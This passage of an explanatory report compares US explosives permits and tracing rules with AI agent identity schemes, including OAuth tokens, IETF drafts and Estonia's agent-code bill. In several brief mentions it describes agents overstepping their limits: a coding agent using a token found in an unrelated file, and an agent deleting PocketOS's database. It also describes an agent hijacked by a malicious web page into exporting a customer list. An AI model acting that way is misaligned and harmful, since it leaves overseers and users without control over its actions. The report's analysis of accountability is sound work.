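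Before the first delivery, the quarry sends the supplier a certified copy of its permit and a list of the people who may accept explosives on its behalf. When the truck arrives, somebody on that list has to show identification. The supplier has to check these, because knowingly selling explosives to a company without a license or permit is a crime. The supplier records the sale and the quarry records the delivery, including the marks on the cartridges, the quantity, and the supplier's name, address and license number. Both keep these records for at least five years.

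The quarry stores the case in a magazine, a locked building or container that must resist theft and be far enough from houses, roads and railways. On any day explosives go in or out, an employee enters the totals in a log. If the magazine held 40 cartridges in the morning, 200 arrived and the crew took 60, the log should show 180 by the end of the next business day. Federal rules don't require the employee to record who took the 60. Someone must check the magazine for signs of a break-in at least every seven days, and the company must count the whole stock at least once a year.

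The crew then loads the cartridges into holes drilled in the rock and fires them. At surface coal mines, a separate federal rule requires a record of each blast with the name, signature and certification number of the blaster in charge. Many states have similar rules for quarries. If a rock from the blast goes through a neighbor's roof, the company will usually have to pay for the damage even if it was careful, because most states apply strict liability to blasting. The permit helps the neighbor only by making the company easy to identify.

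If a count finds 178 cartridges in the magazine instead of 180, the quarry has 24 hours from discovering the shortage to report it to ATF and the local police. A license or permit holder who knows of a theft and doesn't report it can go to prison for up to five years. But the 24 hours start at discovery, which someone could delay until the annual count by falsifying the log.

If a farmer later finds the two cartridges in a ditch, police can read the marks and ask the manufacturer which customers received cartridges from that shift. The manufacturer may name one quarry or a dozen. If one of them had reported two cartridges missing, police could quickly narrow the list.

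Federal storage rules may soon loosen. On the day it finalized the 2003 rules, ATF proposed abolishing one category of magazine, a change it expects to save the industry about $4.9 million over ten years. The public had until November 24 to comment on this and another storage proposal. A final rule on annual notices to local fire departments took effect in October, so firefighters should have more current information about where companies keep explosives.

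### Inspections, thefts and losses

ATF conducted 3,304 compliance inspections of explosives businesses in fiscal year 2025, more than one for every three licenses and permits. That is a far higher rate than for gun licenses, mostly because ATF has only 8,955 explosives licenses and permits to supervise.

Inspectors found no violations in 83% of the explosives inspections, compared with 54% of the gun inspections. The most common explosives violation was a late or inaccurate daily log, with 703 citations, followed by unlawful storage with 90. Only six inspections ended with a recommendation to revoke the license or permit. Explosives companies probably keep better records than gun shops because they have fewer, larger transactions and professional staff who could lose their jobs over a missing case of explosives.

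License and permit holders reported six thefts and 114 losses of explosives in 2025, according to ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report*. Reported losses were down 15% from the previous year. The usual explanation was a record-keeping mistake or explosives that a crew could not retrieve after a misfire. Companies found all of the missing explosives in 12 of the 120 cases and some in one more.

Six thefts a year is very few for an industry that handles billions of pounds of explosives. But this is a count of incidents, and one theft could involve anything from a single detonator to several hundred pounds of dynamite. It would also miss an employee who takes one cartridge at a time and records each as used in a blast. Some of the 114 losses may be thefts that nobody recognized.

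### What bombers use

ATF counted 254 bombings in the United States in 2025. It attributed 92 to improvised explosive devices and 131 to other explosives, with the rest in smaller or unspecified groups. These counts don't show how many bombings used regulated materials, because the "other explosives" group mixes commercial and military explosives with fireworks and homemade mixtures, and an improvised device may also contain a commercial explosive.

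ATF's figures on what exploded give a better idea, although they include accidents as well as bombings. Between 2021 and 2025, investigators identified the main explosive in 661 of the 1,076 entries. Of those 661:

- 362, or 55%, were fireworks and similar pyrotechnics;
- 86, or 13%, were homemade explosives;
- 45, or 7%, were propellants such as gunpowder;
- 27, or 4%, were binary explosives, which sellers supply as two separate ingredients, often for target shooting; and
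- 11, or just under 2%, were dynamite, blasting agents, detonating cord, or cast or liquid explosives.

The remaining 130 were mostly flammable gases, liquids and solids, or materials that ATF didn't classify. The 11 cases are those in which somebody would most clearly have needed a license or permit. The true share of regulated materials is higher, because some of the fireworks were presumably the large display type, but ATF doesn't separate these from the consumer fireworks that anyone can buy. Investigators also failed to identify the explosive in more than a third of the entries. Reporting by state and local police is voluntary, and Arizona accounted for 91 of the 254 bombings in 2025, which may be partly because its police report incidents more thoroughly than most.

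The figure for dynamite is probably low both because permits keep it away from bombers and because bombers don't bother with it when fireworks are cheap and instructions for homemade explosives are easy to find. Bomb squads and police still recorded dynamite as the main material in 94 recoveries in 2025, but in no explosions. Many of those recoveries were probably of old sticks found in barns.

The Oklahoma City bombing of April 19, 1995, which killed 168 people, shows two ways to get bomb materials without a permit. Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols made most of the bomb from ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertilizer. They bought two tons of it under the name Mike Havens from a Kansas farm cooperative, which didn't need an explosives license to sell fertilizer. The paperwork kept by a quarry could not prevent them from breaking in with a drill and stealing blasting explosives and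 detonators.

Investigators identified McVeigh largely through vehicles. They found an axle from the bomber's truck and used its vehicle identification number to trace the truck to a rental shop in Junction City, Kansas. McVeigh was already in jail by then. A state trooper had stopped him about 90 minutes after the explosion because his car had no license plate. The FBI later matched a drill bit from Nichols's house to a padlock from the quarry, which tied Nichols to the theft.

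In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not finished them a decade later.

### The argument over taggants

The truck's axle survived the explosion and still had a readable number. Taggants are meant to give explosives a similar identifying mark. The best-known type is a plastic chip smaller than a grain of sand, with colored layers whose order forms a code. The manufacturer mixes the chips into a batch of explosive, and enough survive the blast that investigators can find some in the debris with a magnet and an ultraviolet lamp. Investigators read the code under a microscope to identify the batch, then use sales records to find out who bought it.

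In the late 1970s, ATF and several manufacturers tested these chips in millions of pounds of commercial explosives. The test also helped solve a murder. In May 1979, a bomb in a pickup truck killed Nathan Allen in Maryland. Investigators traced chips from the wreckage to a dealer in West Virginia, whose records showed a sale to James McFillin, a relative of Allen's. A jury convicted McFillin.

Two months after the murder, an explosion damaged an Arkansas factory that had been working with tagged material. The industry blamed the taggants, although nobody proved they had caused it. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, reported that the taggants had reacted with one kind of gunpowder and one booster explosive in heat tests. It thought taggants could be useful if manufacturers solved the safety problem. Congress soon stopped paying for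 the program.

The Oklahoma City bombing revived the idea of adding tracers to explosives. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 ordered the Treasury Department, which ran ATF at the time, to study it. The department could require manufacturers to add tracers only if the study found that they were safe, would substantially help the police, would not spoil the explosives or seriously harm the environment, and would be worth the cost. The National Rifle Association opposed tracers in gunpowder, and Congress left gunpowder out of the main study and later ordered a separate one.

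In its 1998 report *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings*, the National Research Council advised the government against requiring identification taggants at that time. Bombers seldom used commercial explosives, the costs could be high, and no available taggant had met all the practical requirements. The council recommended more research and said the government should reconsider if the threat grew. Its companion report on gunpowder reached much the same conclusion.

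Taggants used in a quarry would also spread far beyond it, because the chips end up in crushed stone that goes into roads and concrete. Investigators at a bombed building might then find chips from the explosive that a quarry had used to produce the gravel in the building's walls. They could allow for that if the codes changed often enough, but a defense lawyer would certainly raise the possibility.

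Switzerland has required taggants since 1980. Manufacturers change the codes periodically, and a government laboratory keeps the key. Swiss police say the system has helped solve bombings, and it has not made Swiss explosives noticeably more dangerous to handle. The American objection that taggants are impractical therefore looks too broad.

Cost is a stronger objection. The American trial used about one part of taggant to 2,000 parts of explosive. At that rate, tagging all 3.2 billion pounds that Americans used in 2022 would take 1.6 million pounds of coded plastic. Much of the total is bulk explosive that trucks pump into drill holes, so a rule that covered only packaged explosives and detonators would be much cheaper. But if those products account for only a few percent of the explosions that police investigate, tagging them would seldom help investigators, even if the taggant worked perfectly.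 Tagging fireworks and gunpowder would help police catch more bombers, but it would meet far more opposition.

The 1996 Act did require plastic explosives to contain a different kind of additive, whose vapor helps airport scanners and dogs detect them before they go off. This additive carries no code, so it cannot identify a buyer.

### Europe's code on every cartridge

The European Union requires a unique code on each item of civil explosive, while American manufacturers mark only the date and shift of manufacture. The rule comes from a 2008 directive, adopted four years after bombs made with explosives from a mine in northern Spain killed 191 people on trains in Madrid. Manufacturers and importers have had to mark explosives this way since April 2013, and companies have had to keep matching records since April 2015.

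The label has the manufacturer's name, a code that identifies the country, the factory and the individual item, and a barcode or similar mark that a scanner can read. Each cartridge has its own code, and so does its box. On detonating cord, a flexible tube of explosive, the code repeats every five meters so that a thief who cuts off a length will usually take a code with it. Explosives that a company mixes on site and loads directly into a drill hole are exempt.

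Companies must record who has each item at every stage until somebody uses it, and keep the records for ten years afterward. They must also give the authorities a contact who can answer questions outside business hours. A detective who finds a cartridge on a Saturday night should be able to learn within hours which company last had it.

The European rule is clearly better for tracing two cartridges found in a ditch. The code would lead to one delivery to one quarry, while the American date and shift might lead to a dozen customers. The code also makes false entries riskier, because an employee who records a stolen cartridge as used could be caught if someone later finds it. However, the rule requires a great deal of scanning, which is a burden especially for small firms. Because an explosion will normally destroy the label, the code helps mainly with explosives that police find before they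 go off. In Madrid, police did trace suspects from a bomb that failed to explode, but they used the SIM card in its mobile phone.

### Why the names come before the harm

ATF checks a company and its managers before issuing an explosives permit, and the supplier checks the permit before handing over any explosives. A vehicle registry also records the owner's name before any accident, but it doesn't assess the owner, and usually nobody looks up the entry until a camera records the plate or a witness reports it. A gun trace likewise begins when police recover a weapon.

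Explosives are a good candidate for early checks because a single theft can lead to a hundred deaths, and the blast may leave no readable mark for tracing them. There are also few enough customers to make inspecting their storage affordable. ATF would need a far larger staff to do the same for every car owner in Texas.

If explosives disappear from the quarry, ATF should already have the names of everyone the company trusted with them from its staff list, whereas a license plate leads investigators only to the car's owner. Under the U.S. Code's *Licenses and user permits*, a state or local government can also ask ATF to identify people in its area who have received explosives, though for most purchases ATF would have to consult company files for the details. Congress has banned a central record of gun sales but not of explosives sales.

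A list of eight cleared employees doesn't show which of them took two cartridges. Police would need footage from a camera over the magazine door, a record of who had the keys or a confession to find that out. If a burglar cut the lock, all eight may be innocent, and the thief won't be in the permit records.

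## How agent identity systems differ from a register of answerable people

An explosives supplier must see a permit before handing over any explosives, and ATF issues that permit after checking named people. Many websites also check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it. Those credentials can show which key, account or provider a request came from, but they usually don't show who would have to answer for the agent in court.

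### How an agent identifies itself online

Suppose a travel agency wants its booking agent to reserve a hotel room through a customer's loyalty account. The agency creates a pair of cryptographic keys, which are very long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but working out the private key from the public one should be practically impossible. A valid signature shows that the agent's software holds the same key as it did last week, but not whose key it is. Anybody can create a pair in under a second without giving a name, and a company may use one key for thousands of agents.

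The agent then sends the hotel a signed request. Its software calculates the signature from the private key and parts of the message, such as the web address and the time, so the signature won't match if anyone alters those parts on the way. The hotel fetches the public key from the agency's web domain, so a valid signature also links the request to a provider the hotel can look up. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests this way since 2025. But a swindler can buy a domain under a false name, and many agents don't sign their requests. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser and may look exactly like the customer.

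The agent needs an access token to get into the customer's loyalty account, because a signature doesn't give it access. The token is a string of characters that lets software do certain things in an account, usually for a limited time. Many tokens come through OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password. The customer logs in to the hotel chain's site and agrees that the agent may view and make bookings, and the chain issues a token. The token shows that somebody who was logged in to the account approved that kind of action, but not that the customer wanted this particular room or that the name on the account is real.

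Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares the common "bearer" token to cash because anyone who holds it can use it. The coding agent in the PocketOS case could therefore use a token it found in an unrelated file. A service can reduce this danger by binding the token to a key, so that a thief would also need the private key. OAuth has had a method for this since 2023, and in September 2026 its working group discussed another that relies on signed requests. That same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published final guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers.

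The last piece is a record of delegated authority, which shows on whose behalf the agent acted. Many systems don't keep one. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token to export a customer list at two in the morning because a malicious web page told it to. The log shows the employee exporting the list. A standard from 2020 fixes this by putting two identifiers in one token, "sub" for the person who delegated the task and "act" for the agent that carried it out. If one agent passes the work to another, the token can list the earlier agents too, although under the standard services should ignore them when deciding whether to allow access. The "sub" entry is often an account number that means nothing outside the company that issued it.

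None of these technologies requires a verified legal name, an address for legal papers or anyone's agreement to answer a claim. Their designers were mostly trying to control access, and a service can do that without knowing who is behind a request. Similarly, a theater usher can check tickets without asking who bought them, and the theater needs a name only if someone in the audience causes harm.

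### The 2024 proposal for AI IDs

Researchers saw early on that account numbers and tokens would not be enough. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each running instance of an AI system, meaning roughly one chat session with one user. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks one of the sessions. With instance IDs, a hotel could refuse the session that caused trouble and still serve other users of the same model. An investigator could also tell a hijacked session apart from the user's other sessions, which could help settle who was liable.

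The identifiers of the time could not reliably single out one agent. A token usually identified a user or a device, and an account grouped everything that one user's agents did. Software could also send the name of its model, but any other program could send the same name.

Under the proposal, an ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as safety test results, earlier incidents or the name of the company running the system. It could also link an instance to others that it had created. If somebody told one instance to run an influence campaign and it started hundreds more, each aimed at a single voter, linked IDs would let an investigator trace them back to the first. Chan and colleagues also noted that an attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance.

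The proposal came fairly close to a register of answerable people, since an ID could include the user's verified identity, visible only to government authorities. But it said that attaching a user to an ID might be appropriate only where the stakes were high, as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. It recommended limited experiments. For example, a payment service could slow down requests from instances without IDs but should not shut them out. Loosemore's advice two years later, "No signature, no entry," is stricter and applies to software that declares itself to be an agent.

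Since 2024, companies have mostly built tools for granting permission. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common way to connect agents to data and other software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes how the July 2026 version refines the use of OAuth. A single task may involve the user, the application, several connecting programs, one or more servers that issue tokens, and the databases behind them, so it is already hard to know who approved what. Engineers also use the word "registration", but in OAuth it can mean that a program supplies any name to a server and automatically receives an identifier. Outsiders still have no generally accepted way to tell one running instance of an agent from another.

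### Standards work in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed that problem in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a joint session of the OAuth group and a group that works on identities for software as it runs. Participants noted that OAuth has often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a job, because it isn't clear what a website needs to know about the subagent.

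Another session was about audit trails. Mirja Kühlewind requested it in May, arguing in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) that complex communication between agents makes accountability harder. The IETF declined the request in July, but the session went ahead in November. According to the IETF agenda, it was a preliminary meeting of about 90 minutes to discuss what a working group might cover, with no presentations of particular solutions. One draft from May, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), proposes records that would let an investigator follow a task from what the user wanted, through each agent that handled it, to the final action. Such records would be very useful for attribution when several operators' agents deal with one another, a situation that worries the UK's data protection regulator, but the trail could still begin at an account in a false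 name.

The US government's work is at a similar stage. In August, NIST began a series of blog posts on agent identity with *Back to the Future*, in which Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Neither post requires a company to identify itself to anyone. A technical standard would not create a public register either, whereas Estonia's bill would give agents a code in one.

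W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that a group that designs digital credentials at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, had banned nonhuman agents from its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to an individual. At the same meeting, a company demonstrated a system for giving agents identities and tracking what people had authorized them to do.

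Putting a real name on every request would also create a privacy problem. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but worries that shared identifiers would let companies piece together a person's private life. A woman might ask her agent to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is keeping from her employer. The airline needs to know very little of this. One solution is a pseudonymous identifier, with a registry holding the name behind it, much as a motor vehicle agency holds the name behind a plate. The IETF writes protocols, so another organization would have to run the registry and check the names.

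### An identity tied to a chip

Two proposals from 2026 would create registries of agents without requiring a person's name. Both are individual Internet-Drafts with no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying an agent's permanent identifier to a piece of hardware. To enter one of the two highest tiers, an agent must prove that it controls a security chip inside a computer or a plug-in security key, and the manufacturer's certificate must show that the device is genuine. Each device can support only one identity, so a spammer who wanted a thousand identities in those tiers would need a thousand devices. Agents on rented cloud machines or without special hardware can still join at lower tiers. Their entries carry a label showing the weaker proof,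 because the holder can often create more identities at little cost.

The identifier resembles a car's VIN because the registry never deletes it or gives it to another agent. That should help websites recognize an agent that has misbehaved before. It wouldn't stop a determined fraudster, who could buy a new security key for a few tens of dollars and start again with a clean history.

Drake also wants no one to be able to revoke an identity. A website could refuse to deal with an agent, but the registry would still list it. California, by contrast, could keep Waymo's whole fleet off the freeways by amending the company's permit. The draft describes human operators as "accommodated but not required", so an injured person might trace the identifier to a particular security chip and find no name. Whoever sold the computer may know who bought it, but the registry doesn't have to record the buyer's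 name.

### An agent that registers itself

In most proposals for agent identity, an agent's authority is assumed to come from a person or an organization. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) describes how an agent with neither behind it could register. The agent sends a register a signed statement that names itself as the only registrant and beneficiary, with no entry in the field for whoever it acts for. The register demands payment, and the agent pays from funds it holds and resubmits the statement with proof of payment. The register then adds the statement to a permanent log and returns a receipt. Once registered, the agent can earn money when others pay to read its identity record.

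Morrison wants to let such agents take part in commerce, and the draft includes sensible precautions against an agent that pays itself to create false earnings. Morrison also warns that "admission is not liveness", meaning that a receipt proves when the agent entered the register but not that its authority is still current. Morrison was developing software for the scheme in August 2026 and had left it switched off by default.

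Suppose an agent registers in this way, takes $500 from a customer for a market report and never delivers it. With the agent's signature, its register entry and the receipt, the customer may be able to prove which agent cheated her. But she still has nobody to sue, because American law doesn't treat a computer program as a person who can be a defendant, and the entry has no address for legal papers. The register's operator can stop the agent from earning more, but that won't repay her. A court might freeze the agent's money if a payment company holds it and the agent hasn't already moved it.

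The label "owner-less" may also be false. The draft tests for it by checking that the owner field is empty, but somebody probably started the program, gave it money and pays for its server. A swindler could register his own agent as owner-less without using a straw registrant. A car owner who hides behind a Montana company must still have a registered agent there to accept legal papers.

Other drafts would rule this out. According to Morrison, one of them, the Agent Identity Protocol, requires a verifiable person or organization at the start of every chain of authority. That is closer to a vehicle register, although its value would depend on how carefully anyone checked the name.

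Some agents can already open accounts with no person involved. The company Abba Baba has announced a live platform where an agent registers with a cryptocurrency wallet signature, without an email address or any human step.

### A fraudulent order

Suppose an agent uses a stolen card number to order three cameras worth $9,000 from a shop in Denver. The agent runs on a commercial service and signs its requests properly, so the order passes the shop's checks. The shop ships the cameras to a rented mailbox. Two weeks later, the cardholder disputes the charge, and the bank takes the money back from the shop.

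The shop's log holds:

- the time of the order and the internet address of a cloud server;
- a valid signature that matches the agent service's public key;
- a token with the name of its issuer, a customer account number, a code for the agent and permission to spend up to $10,000;
- the cameras' serial numbers, the delivery address, an email address and a phone number; and
- a payment reference and the last four digits of the card.

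This unusually good log shows which service the agent ran on and which account had authorized it to spend money, but the shop still can't name a defendant.

A court would need the account holder's legal name, an address for serving papers, and evidence that he was using the account that day, since somebody might have stolen his login. To hold him liable for fraud, it would have to find that he knew the card was stolen. He could claim that he had lent the account to a friend, or that a malicious web page had hijacked the agent, and the shop couldn't disprove either claim from its log. The agent service may have records of his instructions. To sue the service instead, the shop would need a legal rule that makes the service responsible for what its customers' agents buy. The court would also need jurisdiction, which could be difficult to establish if the account holder lives abroad.

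If the agent had used an ordinary browser, it would probably have appeared in the log as an ordinary customer. Loosemore therefore advises businesses to limit what anybody can do, whether or not the business can detect an agent. Businesses can cap spending, ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase, and send a receipt that lets her challenge it. A $2,000 cap on first orders would have prevented most of the shop's loss without the shop having to identify anyone.

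### Contracts, payment records and subpoenas

A skeptic could reply that the shop can find the account holder without a new register. The agent service has a contract with him and probably charges his card every month, and the bank that issued the card had to verify his identity. In the United States, the shop can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the service for its records. It can then subpoena the bank. A register of agents would mostly copy information that these companies already have.

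The skeptic is largely right about paying customers of a large American service. The subpoenas would often produce a real name, and the rented mailbox gives the police another lead. But a subpoena may take weeks, while a police officer can look up a plate in seconds. A subpoena also requires a lawyer, whose bill could easily exceed the price of three cameras.

Contracts give the shop little help in finding the thief. The agent service's terms bind its customer, but the shop never signed them. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another Internet-Draft, assumes that when an agent from one organization uses another's system, the two organizations generally have no earlier agreement about it. The shop's contract for taking card payments covers who bears the loss, not how to find the thief. Its rules protect the cardholder and, in this case, leave the shop unpaid.

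Payment records can lead to the wrong person, as a cloned plate does. The card used for the cameras leads to the victim of a theft, and the thief may have paid for his agent subscription with another stolen card. A cryptocurrency wallet needn't have a name attached, although an exchange that converts the money into dollars usually has to identify its customer. Much of the harm agents do also involves no purchase, as with the false murder tip sent to the Philadelphia police.

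A subpoena works only if a company within the court's reach has kept useful records. A service that offers free accounts may have only an email address, and it may delete its logs before the shop files a case. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is no agent service to subpoena. The shop could ask his internet provider for the name on the bill, unless he connected through a privacy service that keeps no logs.

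## Estonia's bill to give AI agents a registered code

On November 12, 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a code for an AI agent that acts on their behalf. A register would link the code to its owner, so an Estonian official might be able to look that person up, while the camera shop in Denver would need subpoenas to get from an account number to a person. Nearly all of Estonia's about 1.4 million people have an electronic identity card, so the government can build on a system that most countries lack.

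### From the June announcement to the November bill

Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced the plan in a June 16 post, reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). He had approved a proposal from Eesti.ai, his advisory board on AI, for what he called "an AI personal identification code". According to Stan's *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026), the aim was that people should not have to give a bot their entire digital identity to get a job done. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) gives examples of narrower permissions. An owner might let an agent view data, prepare a document or draw up a payment, or might set a financial limit.

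The June plan covered companies and other organizations as well as individuals. In September the minister of economic affairs and industry, Liina Vahtras (2026), discussed in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* what a registration framework might look like. By late October the government had limited the first stage to individuals, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarizes a story by the public broadcaster ERR. The original plan would have allowed several agents per person. The government intends to see how the system works before it considers going further.

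Reviewers had 12 days to respond to the autumn draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Russian-language Estonian business publication Деловые ведомости. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticized the draft, while the other ministries did not comment. By the deadline, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved it. The cabinet approved the bill anyway, less than three weeks after Daily Baltic reported the objections.

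The bill still has to pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. No first reading had been reported by early December. Time may be short, because Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027, and bills the outgoing parliament has not passed will lapse.

### How the code would work

Every resident of Estonia already has an 11-digit personal code. In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, calls it "an address, not a lock". State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. It also appears on invoices and class lists, because a stranger who knows the code can't act as its owner without the owner's PINs and identity card or phone.

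Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights the company granted her, and a parent can see a child's prescriptions. A company can let one employee prepare payments and require a board member to approve the large ones. Each arrangement is a record that connects two codes and shows who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Software isn't issued a code, so no record can name it. An agent that prepares a tax return has to use its owner's login, and the tax office's system records only the owner.

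The agent code would fill that gap. In August, Ilves described the design under discussion, though he says this is his personal view and not government policy. The code would have the same format as a personal code but start with 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register that links it to the agent's owner. The first digit of a person's code shows their sex and century of birth, and no person's code starts with 9, so any system that reads the codes could tell a person from a machine.

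Suppose Mari wants an agent to prepare her tax return. Under this design, she would register a code for the agent and allow it to view her tax data and fill in the form, but only she could submit it. The tax office would see a code starting with 9, its link to Mari and the limits she had set. If she found an invented deduction in the return, the tax office's log would show that software had entered the deduction and that she had submitted the return.

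Authorities could check the register to see on whose behalf an agent is acting. Daily Baltic mentions no such access for private companies, although a bank or an online shop will often be the first to notice a problem. A company that sees the code but can't look up the name would have to ask the police or a court, much as an American cyclist has to ask someone else to look up a license plate.

The limit of one agent per person may still let someone run many agents under one code. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, another former government technology chief, who points out that one person might run dozens of agents in a day, in dozens of versions. Kotka thinks such a person needs one separate digital identity that all these agents can use. If the bill works that way, Mari's code would show that one of her agents had acted, but not which one. An investigator would have to find that out from Mari's records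 or from the company whose agent she was using.

Public services also need a way to check what an agent may do. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million project for this, running from May 2026 to April 2028. The project distinguishes permission to read information from permission to act, and treats when a person must approve or sign as a separate question. This division is sensible, but if parliament passes the bill this winter, people could have codes long before most services are ready to use them.

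### No legal rights for agents

Bloomberg covered the June announcement under the headline "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers". A former Estonian minister suggested in a national newspaper that the country was about to create the first official nonhuman member of society. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* concludes that an AI agent is now an identity in Estonia.

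The government had encouraged some of this by announcing "digital identities for AI agents". Michal also said it must be clear who is acting for whom "with what rights". In context he meant access rights, such as permission to view a bank balance, which an agent could not assert in court.

Vahtras has since explained that the codes are meant to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and will not give agents identities of their own. Ilves had made much the same point in August, writing that Estonia was extending its existing system of delegated authority to software and was "not (now)" aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood. The word in brackets leaves room for a later government to do so. Under the current plan, the code depends on a human owner, whereas the Internet-Draft would let an agent register with the owner field empty.

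### Cybernetica's objections and the minister's replies

The most damaging criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments to the ministry, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, and warned that adopting it unchanged could be dangerous. Cybernetica advised the ministries not to approve the draft.

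Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR that registering an agent would not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as good as what people get from the ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. He warned that the code could lower overall security if an agent's security was weaker than that and its owner gave it broad authority.

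The ID card shows why. Its private keys stay inside a chip, and the owner types one PIN to log in and another to sign, so a thief needs both the card and the PINs. An agent is supposed to work even while its owner is asleep and can't type a PIN. Its key might be stored in a file on a laptop or a rented server, where malicious software could copy it. If Mari had authorized the agent to sign contracts, whoever copied the key could sign them too, without her ID card or PINs.

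How much this matters depends on what people would do without the code. Somebody who already lets an agent log in as her would be safer with a code that could only view data, even if its authentication was mediocre. But a state-issued code might also encourage people to give agents access to their bank accounts for the first time, which would be a new risk for them. Ansper's warning is about weak security combined with broad authority, so the government could respond by strengthening the security or narrowing the authority. Developing a signing method for software that is as secure as the ID card will take time. Forbidding registered agents to sign anything in the first year would be much quicker, and the limits the government described in June suggest it is leaning towards restrictions of that kind.

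Vahtras's main reply is that people already use agents to go through emails, review bank balances and compare mobile phone plans. Some also let an agent buy a flight and choose the seat, and may give it their credit card details to do so. She argues that these uses show why the state should regulate agents. The smaller first stage also partly answers the charge of poor preparation, since a mistake would affect one agent per volunteer and no companies.

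Neither reply deals with authentication. The flight is also a poor example, because an airline will sell a seat to anyone with a working card, and a foreign airline has little reason to ask for an Estonian code. Registering the agent would not protect the card number.

The government has kept security among the bill's aims. According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the code should distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and connected to a particular person. A register can connect an agent to a person, but safety depends on the kind of authentication that Ansper asked for. The newspaper also reports that supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a PR stunt. The critics are too harsh, because the gap that Ilves describes is real, but a 12-day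 review was bound to make people suspicious.

### The code and the number plate

An agent code would work much like a number plate, though the Estonian register might well be more accurate than a vehicle register. If owners have to sign up with their electronic identity, it will be hard to register under a false name. Someone could still register a code and let another person use it, as some people rent out their bank accounts to fraudsters.

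Authentication also helps prevent copying. License plates are easy to clone, and a driver whose plate is cloned can get a stranger's speeding tickets. Similarly, if a service accepted an agent's code alone, anyone could type in Mari's code, and she would have to prove that the agent wasn't hers. Checking a cryptographic key along with the code would make cloning an agent's identity very difficult.

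Registration under the Estonian bill seems to be voluntary, whereas vehicle plates are compulsory. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) says the bill would "let people register" a code, and Daily Baltic describes the draft the same way. Neither source mentions a duty to display the code or a penalty for using an agent without one. An owner who doesn't register could presumably keep letting the agent use her login, and the tax office would still see only her.

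Banks and public services could push owners to register by refusing to deal with agents that have no code, though an agent that logs in as its owner would still get through. As with silencers in the United States, voluntary registration will probably attract careful owners more than people with something to hide.

Michal said in June that it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but the bill may not settle whether Mari is liable for what her agent does. Teige reports that the bill amends the Public Information Act, which would be an unusual place for a rule on who pays for damage because it deals with access to public information and with state databases.

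Existing law may already hold Mari responsible for what her agent does. In 2019 an expert group advising the Estonian government concluded that AI is a tool, and that what it does counts as the act of the person or body using it. If her agent orders a €900 camera she didn't want, the code would make it hard for her to deny that the agent was hers. She would have a better argument if a malicious web page had hijacked the agent, or if it had exceeded its permissions. Estonia could presume that a registered agent acted with its owner's authority up to the limits on record, much as New York presumes that a driver had the vehicle owner's permission. A shop that could see a €100 limit and still accepted the €900 order would then bear the loss.

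Even a rule like that would cover only part of the problem, because the code identifies the user, and the company that runs the agent may be at fault. The first stage also leaves out companies, which widens this gap. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working for a business, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a developer's own tests, so neither agent could have had a code under the Estonian scheme.

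## The US bill to register AI agent providers with the Federal Trade Commission

A bill before the US Senate would mostly register companies, whereas Estonia plans to start with agents that belong to individuals. The bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require businesses that provide AI agents to register with the FTC before their agents could use special interfaces on the largest online platforms. The platforms would have to give registered providers' agents access.

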